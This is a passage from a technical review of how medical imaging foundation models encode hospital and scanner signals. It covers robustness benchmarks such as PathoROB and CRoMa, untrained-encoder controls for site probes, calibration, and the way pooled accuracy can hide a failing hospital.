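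De Jong and colleagues then examined individual errors. They used breast and colon cancer because all five institutions had supplied both. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a patch the most common label among its neighbours, so its errors come from neighbours with a different cancer. If the hospital had no influence, about one in five of these misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own hospital. The share was higher for every encoder. With Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital in more than 95% of cases. De Jong and colleagues call these same-hospital neighbours same-centre confounders.

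A linear probe can ignore embedding directions that reflect the hospital, but logistic regression still made more errors on the patches that nearest-neighbour classifiers misclassified because of the hospital. Some of this overlap may arise because patches with little recognisable tissue are hard for any classifier.

BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped create PathoROB, describes a classifier that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue. The classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

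### PathoROB and the ranking in 2026

PathoROB has four datasets with about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. The Camelyon dataset contains lymph node patches from two Dutch hospitals, with and without breast cancer metastases. Tolkach-ESCA contains six types of oesophageal tissue from three centres. The other two datasets come from TCGA. One combines four cancer types with four centres, and the other, TCGA 2×2, has 94 small sets that each combine two cancer types with two centres. In the datasets that Grisi and colleagues describe, every combination of class and centre has the same number of patches, so knowing the hospital does not help predict the disease.

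Kömen and colleagues found robustness problems in all 20 encoders they tested. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and encoders trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69.

The next table shows scores published in 2026 for encoders without later robustness training. The figures for GenBio-PathFM and Midnight-12k come from *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, and the others from Li and colleagues' report on HERO.

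| Encoder | Training slides | Camelyon | TCGA 2×2 | Tolkach-ESCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | 575,000 | 0.836 | 0.884 | 0.956 | 0.892 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 177,000 | 0.862 | 0.838 | 0.959 | 0.886 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.806 | 0.822 | 0.955 | 0.861 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 1 million | 0.645 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.814 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.478 | 0.858 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| UNI2-h | 350,000 | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
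| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.399 | 0.738 | 0.754 | 0.630 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.145 | 0.747 | 0.902 | 0.598 |
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

HERO has the highest average, but its lead is smaller than the HERO report suggests, because Li and colleagues compared it with six encoders that did not include GenBio-PathFM. GenBio-PathFM's average is only 0.006 lower, and it scores higher than HERO on two of the three datasets. The two are effectively tied, since scores for the same encoder can differ by more than 0.006 between papers. H-Optimus-0, for instance, scored 0.800 in one of the 2026 fine-tuning studies and 0.811 in the other. Fine-tuned encoders score higher still, with Mascaret, a version of Midnight-12k, reaching 0.924.

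The number of training slides explains only part of the ranking. Midnight-12k matches UNI2-h despite training on about a thirtieth as many slides, and HERO beats Virchow2 with less than a fifth as many. Li and colleagues note that their comparison can't separate the effect of slide count from the effects of slide selection, architecture or training method.

Camelyon, a dataset from two hospitals, has a large effect on the average and largely determines the order of the models. HERO leads UNI2-h by 0.29 on Camelyon, by 0.08 on TCGA 2×2 and by 0.03 on Tolkach-ESCA. The index also uses a smaller share of the patches in Camelyon than in the other datasets.

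### A margin for every patch

For each encoder, PathoROB finds the *k* at which a nearest-neighbour classifier best predicts the disease. It then uses the median of these values for all encoders. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues obtained *k* = 11. A patch's 11 nearest neighbours among 20,400 patches usually share both its disease and its hospital, so they add nothing to SO or OS. The first neighbour that counts towards either typically appears at about rank 149.

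As a result, only 10% to 46% of Camelyon patches contribute to the index, depending on the encoder. UNI2-h's score is based on 13% of the patches and CONCHv1.5's on 46%, so two encoders' scores can describe different patches. The problem is much smaller on the other datasets, where *k* is 61 or 71 and at least two thirds of the patches contribute.

Grisi and colleagues propose the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), which gives every patch a score. For each patch, they find the five nearest patches with the same disease from other hospitals and average their distances to get *d*(SO). They do the same for the five nearest patches with another disease from the same hospital to get *d*(OS). The margin is

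CRoMa = (*d*(OS) − *d*(SO)) / (*d*(OS) + *d*(SO))

If *d*(SO) is 0.2 and *d*(OS) is 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A positive margin means disease matters more than hospital around that patch, and a negative margin means the reverse. Multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the margin unchanged, so placing all embeddings close together does not in itself raise an encoder's margin.

The table gives results for some of the 20 pathology encoders on Camelyon.

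| Encoder | PathoROB index | Patches that contribute to it | Median CRoMa | Patches with a margin of zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 31% | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 0.662 | 36% | 0.20 | 23% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.842 | 38% | 0.19 | 9% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.478 | 20% | 0.11 | 35% |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.664 | 17% | 0.08 | 22% |
| UNI2-h | 0.515 | 13% | 0.04 | 37% |
| UNI | 0.108 | 10% | −0.03 | 65% |
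| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 17% | −0.21 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 0.013 | 12% | −0.44 | 99% |

The median alone can mislead. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median, but CONCH has nearly twice as many patches for which the hospital matters at least as much as the disease. Midnight-12k has a higher median than H-optimus-1 but also more such patches. On all three datasets, every encoder had a negative average margin among its worst tenth of patches.

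Grisi and colleagues ranked the 20 encoders by median margin on Camelyon, Tolkach-ESCA and the TCGA set with four cancer types, and the rankings were similar. The rank correlations between pairs of datasets were 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The main exception was Midnight-12k, which came seventh on Camelyon and first on the other two. It was pretrained only on TCGA slides, which may have helped on the TCGA dataset, but Phikon was also pretrained on TCGA and did badly there.

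CRoMa ranks encoders much as the PathoROB index does, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.95, so a researcher who only wants to choose between encoders gains little from it. Its main advantage is that it shows which patches are affected. A hospital could then check whether those patches come from a particular tumour type or patient group, though Grisi and colleagues have not yet tested this use.

A margin also depends on how finely one defines the biological classes. Grisi and colleagues tested four encoders that produce one embedding per slide, using prostate biopsies from two centres. Only PRISM had a positive median margin when the classes were cancer and benign tissue, and all four medians were negative when the classes were six grade groups. The test with grade groups used more biopsies, so the labels may not explain the whole change. But neighbouring grades look alike, so a small hospital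 effect can easily outweigh the difference between them.

TITAN was among the encoders with a negative median in both tests, although it had stayed accurate when Chai and colleagues changed the scanner for sarcoma slides. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the sarcoma test changed only the scanner, whereas the prostate centres also differ in their patients and tissue preparation.

### Predicting the hospital from the embedding

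A probe can usually identify which hospital a pathology image came from. In the study by de Jong and colleagues, logistic regression identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for every foundation model, but the cancer type with at most 83% accuracy. BIFOLD reports 88% to 98% accuracy in identifying the centre for the encoders in PathoROB.

Hospital probes and neighbour scores rank encoders in nearly the same way. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.94 between median CRoMa, a neighbour score, and how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the hospital. Both measures use the same distances between embeddings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

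A high hospital score may not mean that pretraining taught the encoder to recognise hospitals. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) tested this explanation with brain MRI, using three encoders with the same SwinUNETR architecture. One was pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, one was pretrained on CT scans, and one had random weights and no training, as a negative control. As a second control, Rahbar shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels and gave the 1,728 brightness values directly to the probe.

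The scans came from ABIDE-I, a collection of brain scans from people with and without autism. Rahbar used 546 people from six sites and repeated the main test on six different sites in ABIDE-II. Preparation was minimal, and the skull stayed in the image. The score corrects balanced accuracy for guessing among *K* sites:

score = (balanced accuracy − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

A score of 0 means prediction no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect prediction. With six sites, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 96%. The table shows the site scores for the deepest layer of each encoder and for the raw image.

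| Input to the probe | ABIDE-I | ABIDE-II |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretrained on brain MRI | 0.948 | 0.87 |
| Encoder pretrained on CT | 0.926 | 0.79 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.956 | 0.88 |
| Raw image, 12 × 12 × 12 voxels | 0.95 | not reported |

The encoder scores are averages over 50 random splits of the people into training and test groups. The raw-image score comes from a single split of 331 people, so it is less certain.

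The untrained encoder predicted the site as well as the pretrained ones. This result held across other architectures and random weights. Rahbar also built untrained vision transformers and ResNets, each with three sets of random weights, and the site scores averaged 0.92 for the transformers and 0.99 for the ResNets.

A random network can do this because it still computes weighted sums of nearby voxels. If one site's scans have a brighter background or show more of the neck, those sums will differ on average from another site's, whatever the weights. A linear probe then only has to detect that difference to tell the sites apart.

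A site score of 0.948 alone is therefore almost no evidence of what pretraining did. The encoder may have learned to detect the site during pretraining, its architecture may preserve the site signal without training, or the signal may be so obvious in the scan that detecting it doesn't require an encoder. The two controls distinguish these explanations, and in this study they support the last one. Because the signal is already in the scans, developers have to train the encoder to ignore it or remove it separately. More varied training data might have prevented the signal if pretraining had created it.

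The controls do not make the encoder safe, because a tool built on its embeddings can still use the site as a shortcut, wherever the signal came from. The controls also provide a baseline for encoders that suppress the site signal, since such an encoder should score clearly below its untrained copy. On ABIDE-II, the CT-pretrained encoder scored 0.79 and the untrained one scored 0.88, which weakly suggests suppression, but the intervals for the two scores overlap.

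The scores on ABIDE-I are so close to the maximum that pretraining could add little. Rahbar's minimal preparation may have made the sites unusually easy to recognise, because differences in the field of view and the tissue outside the brain remained visible. Repeating the controls after removing the skull and aligning the brains would show whether the raw image still scores as well as the encoders. Raising the resolution to 1 mm voxels made almost no difference.

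### How one data split created false advantages

Rahbar also checked whether either pretrained encoder predicted age, sex or autism diagnosis better than the untrained one. Testing both encoders at five layers on these three labels gave 30 comparisons.

With a single split of the data into training and test groups, pretraining was ahead by at least 0.05 in five comparisons. The largest gap was for autism diagnosis in the second layer, where the brain-pretrained encoder scored 0.241 and the untrained encoder scored 0.084. When Rahbar averaged over 50 splits, this gap shrank to 0.023. Pretraining was still ahead by at least 0.05 in only one of the 30 comparisons, with overlapping intervals, while the untrained encoder was ahead by that much in nine.

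A single division of the data can mislead because the test group is small. It contained 30% of the 546 people, or about 164. A score gap of 0.157 between two diagnostic groups equals about 8 percentage points of balanced accuracy, or roughly 13 people. Choosing a different test group can easily change the result by several people. With 30 comparisons, chance has probably also inflated the largest gap.

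Repeated divisions reduce this noise, but they reuse the same people. Rahbar reports extremely small *p*-values for the comparison of site scores over 200 divisions, and notes that they describe variation between divisions and not between pretrained models. These *p*-values also don't measure how much the result would change with a different group of 546 people.

It is also unclear whether Rahbar's comparison, which found no advantage for pretraining, would have detected a real one. All the encoders predicted age, sex and diagnosis poorly, with no score above 0.41 on ABIDE-I in the main analysis. A label that a pretrained encoder is known to predict well would be a useful positive control.

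The choice of layer affected the scores more than pretraining did. On ABIDE-I, the encoders' middle layer predicted age best, explaining 36% to 43% of its variation. In the deepest layer, which developers most often reuse, this fell to between 2% and 13%, while the site score was about 0.95.

### Batch effects in functional MRI

Functional MRI (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen over time, which reflect brain activity. Researchers often call differences between sites or scanning periods "batch effects". Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested two frozen fMRI encoders in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*. BrainLM learned by reconstructing hidden parts of the signal, and SwiFT by contrastive training.

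ADHD-200 is a collection of scans from children and adolescents with and without ADHD. Linear classifiers identified which of nine sites or batches a scan came from with about 94% accuracy using BrainLM and 89% using SwiFT. They predicted ADHD with 65% to 67% accuracy using BrainLM and 70% to 71% using SwiFT.

Even these modest diagnostic results may depend a good deal on which site each participant came from. Always predicting "healthy" would be right for about 64% of the 760 participants. Two sites supplied only healthy participants, and at two others most participants had ADHD. Predicting the more common diagnosis at each site, with no other information, would be right for 67% of participants, and BrainLM's embeddings did no better.

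Tao and colleagues also created an extreme case of this shortcut. They combined healthy participants from one site with ADHD patients from another and trained a classifier to separate them. It was 100% accurate, even when they swapped the sites' roles. When both sites contributed both groups, accuracy with SwiFT's embeddings was only 61%, lower than the roughly 73% from always predicting "healthy". The classifier in the extreme case had probably learned only to recognise the site.

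Tao and colleagues also ran the same tests on correlations between the activity of different brain regions, a comparison that resembles a raw-input control because the correlations need no pretrained model. Participants from the same site were much less tightly grouped in these correlations than in the embeddings. On ADHD-200, a statistic that compares variation between sites with variation within them was 30 for the correlations, 132 for SwiFT and 524 for BrainLM.

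Tao and colleagues conclude that the encoders amplify batch effects. This may be true, but their comparison can't establish it. Calculating correlations removes each region's average signal and overall strength, which may carry much of the scanner's influence, and the encoders received the signals before that step. Testing an untrained copy of BrainLM and the original signals would show whether pretraining strengthened the site signal or the correlations removed it.

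Rahbar's fMRI experiment shows why both controls, the untrained encoder and the raw input, are necessary. A probe on the table of correlations had a site score of 0.81 and explained 51% of the variation in age. After five layers of random weights, the site score was still 0.36, but almost none of the age information remained. If a pretrained encoder predicted age better than an untrained one, the reason could be that pretraining preserved information that random layers destroy. Only a comparison with the raw input would show whether the encoder had made age easier to predict.

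### Patients or machines

A high hospital score may come from the machines, the laboratory's methods or the patients. Rahbar cites an fMRI study in which Yamashita and colleagues scanned the same people at several sites to separate differences in equipment from differences in the people each site recruited. Both were about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* plots Phikon-v2 embeddings of Camelyon slides from five Dutch hospitals. Patches from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model form a single cluster. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner, and their patches form two separate clusters. This suggests that the scanner affects these embeddings more than the patients or the laboratory do, although five hospitals is a small sample.

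In ADHD-200, however, the third of three groups scanned at Peking University stands apart in BrainLM's embeddings, even though all three were scanned with the same scanners and settings. The third group was all boys with an average age of 13, while the first was 60% girls with an average age of 11. But Tao and colleagues found that the clusters hardly changed when they adjusted for age and sex. Something else about the participants, the scanning sessions or the processing may have differed, but the site label doesn't show which.

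Balanced sampling removes one of these problems. If each hospital contributes as many tumour patches as healthy ones, the hospital doesn't predict the diagnosis, so a probe can't use it as a shortcut within that dataset. Balancing also makes neighbour scores easier to interpret, because one can calculate what random embeddings would score.

A dataset is balanced only for the labels that researchers use. Suppose hospitals A and B contribute equal numbers of tumour patches, but A's mostly show large metastases and B's mostly show tiny ones. An encoder that correctly separates the two kinds will place tumour patches from the same hospital together, and its robustness index may fall because it has captured a real biological difference.

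Similarity between patches from the same patient can also be mistaken for a hospital effect. Grisi and colleagues exclude neighbours from the same slide, but a patient may have several slides. A tumour patch and a healthy patch from two slides of one patient count as OS, as though the hospital had made them similar. Excluding all slides from the same patient would avoid this.

Balancing also can't fill combinations that are missing from the data, such as ADHD patients at the two ADHD-200 sites that supplied none. The number of combinations grows quickly as more variables are balanced. Two diagnoses, six hospitals, two sexes and five age groups make 120 combinations, many of which would be empty or nearly empty in a collection the size of ABIDE-I.

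Covariate adjustment can handle more variables with fewer people. For each number *z* in the embedding, one fits a formula such as

*z* = *β₀* + *β₁* × age + *β₂* × sex + *β₃* × diagnosis + remainder

and then trains the site probe on the remainders. When Rahbar did this, site scores kept 95% to 99.8% of their value. The raw-image results support the same conclusion. The tiny images predicted site almost perfectly but explained only 7% of the variation in age, so age is unlikely to be how the probe recognised the site.

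The adjustment accounts only for what the researchers recorded. Rahbar mentions head movement during the scan as a possible remaining cause, and medication or other illnesses could also differ between sites. A linear adjustment also misses nonlinear effects. For example, brain structure changes differently in childhood and old age, so a single slope can't describe both.

Adjustment can also remove too much when hospitals' patients hardly overlap in traits such as age. In the ABIDE-I data that Tao and colleagues used, participants averaged 10 years old at one site and 34 at another. Suppose that *z* averages 0 at the first site and 2.4 at the second. A slope of 0.1 per year of age would account for the entire difference, even if the scanners had caused all of it. Adjusting for age would then lower the site score, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the difference came from the patients.

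## What downstream accuracy hides

Most studies judge an encoder by downstream accuracy, the performance of a predictor built on its embeddings. A harmless scanner or hospital signal would leave the predictions unchanged, but accuracy alone does not settle whether a signal is harmless. The score also depends on how hard the test is, how researchers average over hospitals, how they train the predictor, and whether the task needs the information that a new scanner removes.

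### Near-perfect scores that cannot rank encoders

Encoders can all score so highly on familiar images that the differences between them mean little. Sharma and Tapadiva trained linear probes on embeddings from 15 frozen encoders to sort white blood cells into five types. They trained the probes only on images from Acevedo, a collection made with one type of CellaVision device, then applied them unchanged to three collections from other devices and laboratories.

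The main score is macro-F1. The F1 score for a cell type is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of those cells that the probe finds) and precision (the share of its labels for that type that are correct). Macro-F1 averages the five F1 scores, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. The table gives the results for seven of the encoders.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Acevedo | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
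|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DinoBloom-S | blood cells | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| DINOv2-B | natural images | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Lunit-DINO | pathology | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
| DinoBloom-L | blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| Phikon | pathology | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| CLIP-B/16 | natural images with captions | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |

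All 15 encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on Acevedo. The paper reports that macro-F1 fell by 34% to 72% on the other collections, although individual drops in its main table range from 29% to 75%. DinoBloom-L was narrowly the best encoder on Acevedo and also ranked first on Matek, but it came fifth on Raabin and tenth on MLL23, where it scored 0.15 below RedDino.

The Acevedo test set had about 3,090 images, so if macro-F1 behaved like plain accuracy, the gap between DinoBloom-L and RedDino would be about nine images. The test may also have been unusually easy, because cells from one person could appear in both the training and test sets. Sharma and Tapadiva split the data by image because patient identifiers were often missing.

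DinoBloom-L's tenth place depends partly on image size. The benchmark gave every encoder images 224 pixels wide, but DinoBloom's default is 518. In a smaller comparison on MLL23, the larger size raised DinoBloom-L's score from 0.559 to 0.628, which would put it near the middle of the ranking. It still scored below RedDino (0.646) and the smaller DinoBloom-S (0.698).

The encoders' ranking also changed when the training images came from collections other than Acevedo. Sharma and Tapadiva used each of the four collections in turn as the source of training images, which gave 12 pairs of source and target. The median rank correlation between source and target scores was 0.45, and in eight of the 12 pairs the best encoder on the source was not the best on the target. The encoder with the highest Acevedo score was also the best on Matek, but its macro-F1 was 6 points below the best on Raabin and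 15 points below the best on MLL23.

A good score on a supposedly new dataset can also mislead if the encoder was pretrained on that dataset. DinoBloom's pretraining data included Matek, Raabin and MLL23. To see how much such exposure can help, Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned DINOv2-S, an encoder with no special training on blood cells, on labelled Matek images. Its macro-F1 rose by 0.28 on Matek and by 0.15 on MLL23. This experiment used labels, so exposure during self-supervised pretraining may help less. Exposure also does not guarantee a good score, since DinoBloom-L scored low on MLL23 despite being pretrained on it.

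Macro-F1 can hide a serious error in one cell type. On MLL23, the probe on DinoBloom-B recognised only 16% of lymphocytes and labelled 57% as neutrophils, while the probe on DINOv2-B recognised 82%. Laboratories report the percentage of each cell type in a patient's blood, so if 30% of a patient's white cells were lymphocytes, this mislabelling by DinoBloom-B's probe would alone add about 17 percentage points to the reported share of neutrophils.

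### Confidence that stays high when accuracy falls

A wrong prediction does less harm if the tool signals that it is unsure. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

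where *n_b* is the number of predictions in the bin and *n* is the total. Sharma and Tapadiva used 15 bins. Average ECE was 0.004 on Acevedo and 0.35 on the other collections, where the probes were mostly far too confident. In a typical case, a probe might be 90% confident and right only 55% of the time.

The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant *T* before turning them into probabilities. If two classes have raw scores of 4 and 0, the classifier's confidence in the first class is 98% at *T* = 1 and 73% at *T* = 4. The order of the scores stays the same, so temperature scaling corrects the confidence but doesn't change any diagnosis.

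Choosing *T* on Acevedo hardly helped, because the probes were already well calibrated there and the best value was about 1. The error on the other collections fell only to about 0.32. Using a few labelled images from the new source worked much better, as the next table shows.

| Labelled images used to choose *T* | ECE on the new collection |
|---|---|
| None, no temperature scaling | 0.351 |
| 4 | 0.165 |
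| 16 | 0.100 |
| 32 | 0.088 |
| 64 | 0.081 |
| All | 0.074 |

A hospital could probably label 32 cells in an afternoon. But the remaining error is about 20 times the error on Acevedo, and the probe makes as many mistakes as before.

Many medical tools flag patients whose score exceeds a fixed threshold, without showing a probability. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC can stay the same while a tool with a fixed threshold fails, as in the earlier example of a scanner that adds 3 to every score.

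Suppose healthy patients' scores average 0 and diseased patients' average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the tool flags anyone above 1. It finds 84% of the diseased patients and wrongly flags 16% of the healthy ones. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.5, the AUC stays at 0.92, but the tool now finds only 69% of the diseased patients. It also flags fewer healthy patients, about 7%, so a hospital that monitored only false alarms would think the tool had improved.

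When Thiringer and colleagues rescanned breast cancer slides, AUC stayed similar but the predicted probabilities shifted. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites a related result for counting dividing cells, where F1 at a fixed threshold, calibration and count error gave conflicting results when the images changed.

### Averages that hide a failing hospital

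Training on data from many hospitals usually raises the average score, but some hospitals may still get poor results. For *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025), Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues collected ten mammography datasets from several continents. They used the seven with diagnostic labels to train linear probes on frozen embeddings to classify scans as healthy, benign or malignant.

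With MammoCLIP, an encoder pretrained on mammograms, a probe trained on one dataset averaged an F1 of 0.73 on that dataset and 0.32 on the others. A single probe trained on all the datasets together averaged 0.65, but its performance still varied between datasets. The standard deviation was 0.14, which would typically put some datasets near 0.5 and others near 0.8.

Germani and colleagues also tried GroupDRO, a training method that gives more weight to the datasets with the worst results. For grading breast density, it raised MammoCLIP's average F1 from 0.59 to 0.66 and cut the standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.08. For diagnosis, it lowered the average from 0.65 to 0.57 and left the standard deviation unchanged. They think this is because the datasets contain such different diagnoses.

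The proportion of malignant scans differed greatly between datasets. After the researchers selected their samples, the Iraqi dataset had 125 malignant scans and no benign ones, while the Lebanese dataset had 1,993 benign scans and two malignant ones. Both malignant Lebanese scans were in the training set, so the Lebanese test set contained no cancers. A probe that recognised Lebanese images and never predicted cancer for them would make no mistakes on the Lebanese test images, but it would miss every cancer at that hospital. These differences, together with small test sets, may also account for some of the spread in F1, so a low score on one dataset isn't necessarily caused by its scanners.

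Differences in prevalence between hospitals can make a probe perform well on pooled data. For example, hospitals A and B each image 1,000 people, of whom 400 have the disease at A and only 50 at B. The probe uses no anatomical information. It identifies the hospital from its images and gives everyone at A a high score and everyone at B a low one.

| Group | People | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
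| A, diseased | 400 | diseased | 100% |
| A, healthy | 600 | diseased | 0% |
| B, diseased | 50 | healthy | 0% |
| B, healthy | 950 | healthy | 100% |

Within each hospital, everyone has the same score, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. In the pooled data, 89% of the diseased people (400 of 450) have the high score, compared with 39% of the healthy ones (600 of 1,550). The pooled AUC is (1 + 0.89 − 0.39)/2 = 0.75. The tool therefore appears moderately useful even though it has learned nothing about the disease and misses every diseased person at hospital B.

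In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

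Indiana's patients and equipment also differed, so Zech and colleagues ran a controlled version of the experiment. They created training sets of equal size and overall prevalence that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Compared with equal prevalence at both hospitals, a tenfold difference improved the networks' performance on the pooled test images but worsened it on the Indiana images.

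Relying on a pooled score can lead a developer to choose the worse model. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a network on US and UK mammograms. In the test set, 0.9% of US exams and 31% of UK exams showed cancer. The next table compares this network with one trained on as many cancers and as many healthy exams from the US as from the UK.

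| Network | AUC, US | AUC, UK | AUC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Balanced training | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |

Balanced training improved the results in both countries but lowered the combined AUC. The original network's combined AUC was higher because it gave UK exams higher scores whether or not they showed cancer.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often this kind of shortcut does harm. They trained networks to detect nine findings on chest X-rays from one or two of four sources. For each pair of sources, they calculated accuracy separately for diseased and healthy patients at each source and took the lowest of the four figures. Adding training data from the second source lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 cases (43%), even though the test included images from that source. In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy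 rose for the groups that a hospital shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others. Equalising disease prevalence between the sources often helped, but not always.

These three studies trained whole networks rather than probes on frozen embeddings. The mechanism should still apply to frozen encoders, because their embeddings usually contain a hospital signal that a probe can use.

Reporting results for each hospital makes this kind of failure visible. *Cyst-X* (2025), a study of pancreatic cysts on MRI, reports both a pooled AUC and an average of the centres' AUCs. It explains that the pooled AUC measures how well a model ranks patients from all centres together, while the average measures how well it separates patients within each centre. The choice between them can change which method appears better. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital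 discrimination* (2026), a study of stomach tissue from five hospitals, found that two ways of combining patch embeddings had similar average AUCs, but one had a higher pooled AUC. The averages also hid large differences between hospitals. One standard method had an AUC of 0.77 at one and 0.88 at another.

Separate results for each site show where a model fails, but not why. *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis* (2021) examined models that detect collapsed lungs and found that factors such as patient demographics and image properties could account for up to 60% of the performance gap between sites.

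### Scores that mix the encoder with its later training

When developers fine-tune a model before testing it, the robustness score reflects both the pretrained model and the fine-tuning. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, two foundation models that outline structures in medical images. They fine-tuned each model in several ways, altered the test images in software and measured how much intersection over union (IoU) fell. IoU is the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the total area they cover together.

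One method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves memory by leaving each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and training only a correction *BA*, the product of two narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than *W*. Across both models, all the alterations together lowered IoU by an average of 0.048 after LoRA and 0.025 after full fine-tuning. The table shows the average fall for general alterations such as noise and blur.

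| Model | Full fine-tuning | Only the decoder trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| SAM-Med2D | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.051 |

MedSAM and SAM-Med2D appear equally robust after full fine-tuning, but with LoRA, SAM-Med2D loses twice as much as MedSAM. Because the same pretrained SAM-Med2D weights do well after full fine-tuning, the LoRA results alone don't show that its pretraining made it fragile. Training only the decoder, which is closest to using a frozen encoder, gives a result different from both.

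The results don't show that LoRA is inherently fragile. For MedSAM, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was small, and on skin and bowel images LoRA lost less under general alterations. Models tuned with LoRA were also less accurate on unaltered images. SAM-Med2D's IoU for bowel polyps was 0.63 after LoRA and 0.83 after full fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues report a single learning rate for their segmentation experiments, which may have suited LoRA poorly.

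In pathology, researchers have used LoRA to make encoders more robust. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* trains LoRA corrections on matched tiles. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, also propose LoRA to make pathology features generalise better. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* cites evidence that LoRA-adapted models are among the best at recognising dividing cells in unfamiliar images. The training objective probably matters more than the choice of which weights to update.

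Cui and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about images, but the effect of fine-tuning is harder to isolate in these tests. After LoRA fine-tuning, MedGemma's accuracy at locating structures fell from 65% to 22% when the images were altered, while its performance at writing captions without fine-tuning hardly changed. They conclude that fine-tuning improves performance but reduces robustness. However, only the locating task involved fine-tuning, and that task may be more sensitive to image quality, because a slightly shifted box can count as wrong when a caption would still be right.

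Freezing the encoder removes most of this ambiguity, but the choice of head still matters. Sharma and Tapadiva repeated their blood-cell tests with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The rank correlation between encoders' scores on Acevedo and MLL23 was 0.77 with this classifier and 0.27 with the linear probe, although the embeddings were identical. On Raabin, the correlation was slightly lower with the nearest-neighbour classifier (0.34) than with the linear probe (0.43), so neither head gives a reliable ranking.

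### Tasks that do not need fine detail

Accuracy on a task can also stay high when an encoder has lost information that the task doesn't need. An enlarged heart changes the outline of a large part of a chest X-ray, so a probe can detect it from an embedding that contains no trace of a 5 mm nodule. If a new machine blurred small nodules, the score for enlarged hearts would barely change.

In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five frozen encoders on about 493,000 chest X-rays from three collections. They altered a tiny area in half the images, for example by blurring a small square or adding a faint texture like that of lung scarring. They then trained a linear probe to tell altered from unaltered images using the encoder's embedding, which was the class token or an equivalent summary of the whole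 image.

The probes did no better than guessing (AUC 0.500 to 0.503) at detecting a blurred square 4 or 8 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel image. Their AUC was at most 0.527 for the scar-like texture in a 32-pixel square. The texture was easy to detect in the image itself, since a linear classifier given only the pixels around the known location had an AUC of about 1. Yet probes on the same kind of embedding detected an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and lung lesions with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.91.

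Muthyala and colleagues also applied the disease classifiers to altered images. No encoder's AUC fell by more than 0.0013 on average. This is excellent robustness by the usual standard, but the classifiers were stable partly because the alterations barely changed the embeddings.

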